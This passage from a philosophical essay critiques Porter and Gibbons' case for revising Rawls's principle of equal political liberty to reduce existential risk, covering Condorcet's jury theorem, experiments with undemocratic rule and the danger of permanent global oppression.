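| Citizens of a just society would be wiser than today's voters | Rawls himself assumes that people's knowledge is limited and their judgement biased |
| Existential risk makes conditions unfavourable, so Rawls's principles do not apply anyway | Rawls thought American conditions favourable despite the threat of nuclear war |
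| People could not live with a lesser share of political power | They could if it better protected their fundamental interests |
| Rawls requires unanimous agreement, so his method is itself democratic | People could agree unanimously on undemocratic principles |
| A democratic constitution can restrain majorities | Democratic constitutions vary widely, but most democracies do little about existential risk |
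| Crowds can be wiser than experts | Only if the voters are competent enough, which the evidence does not support |
| Reforms could make democracies think further ahead | Far-sighted voters can still be ignorant, and some reforms, such as extra weight for young people's votes, already break political equality |

The answer about favourable conditions also matters for surveillance. If the threat of nuclear war did not suspend the priority of liberty, the mere existence of another catastrophic danger can't suspend it either.

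The dispute about crowds depends on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 10,001 people vote independently and each is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right 49 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters are right at least half the time about existential risk, and add that elections rarely offer a choice about it.

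They accept that today's democracies do better than today's autocracies in many ways, such as avoiding famine, but reply that liberal institutions may deserve the credit rather than democracy. They add that autocracies are the wrong comparison, since nobody has tried most of the liberal alternatives to democracy. This is fair, but it means their case rests on untested systems.

The proposed experiments also seem unlikely to settle the matter. A risk of one in six over a century is about 0.18 per cent a year. A country could choose its legislators by lot for fifty years without learning whether it had lowered that figure, and a pandemic that began elsewhere would kill its people too. Porter and Gibbons concede that nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which system copes best, so they would judge each system by how well it promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general.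 That test is sensible, but passing it would show only that a system governs well in ordinary matters.

The argument also relies on too low a standard. Nobody can be sure that freedom of religion or of the press always minimizes existential risk either. If such doubt gives the parties a reason not to require one liberty, it gives them a reason not to require any liberty. Porter and Gibbons accept that similar arguments might lead to further revisions of Rawls's principles. Rawls sets a higher standard, under which a defender of unequal political liberty must show that the people with less of it would accept this in return for greater protection of their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons think the exchange is plausibly in those people's interest, but until some undemocratic system has been shown to reduce the risk, nobody can say what protection those people would receive.

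### Permanent oppression

Porter and Gibbons count permanent universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died, because people living under it could no longer develop or exercise their moral powers. The parties must therefore ask whether giving up equal political liberty would make such oppression more likely. Suppose an undemocratic system lowered the risk of extinction this century from 16 to 14 per cent but raised the risk of permanent oppression from 1 to 4 per cent. The combined risk would rise from 17 to 18 per cent, so the parties should reject the change.

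The figures are invented, but there is a reason to expect some increase. Rawls notes that even people who value the political liberties only as a means can treat them as basic, because citizens need them to protect their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons would keep freedom of speech and conscience. If the ruling experts began to weaken those freedoms, citizens who had lost the vote could still complain, but they could no longer vote the experts out. They might also be unable to end the experiment, even if it had plainly failed.

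For a single country this would be a serious loss but not an existential catastrophe, because free countries would remain. Experimentalism depends on many independent states trying different things and copying what works. It fits badly with the global authority Bostrom describes, and he fears that a captured world government would never allow such experiments. An undemocratic power that watched everyone on earth could make its own mistakes permanent, and by Porter and Gibbons' definition that could be one of the catastrophes the parties most want to avoid.
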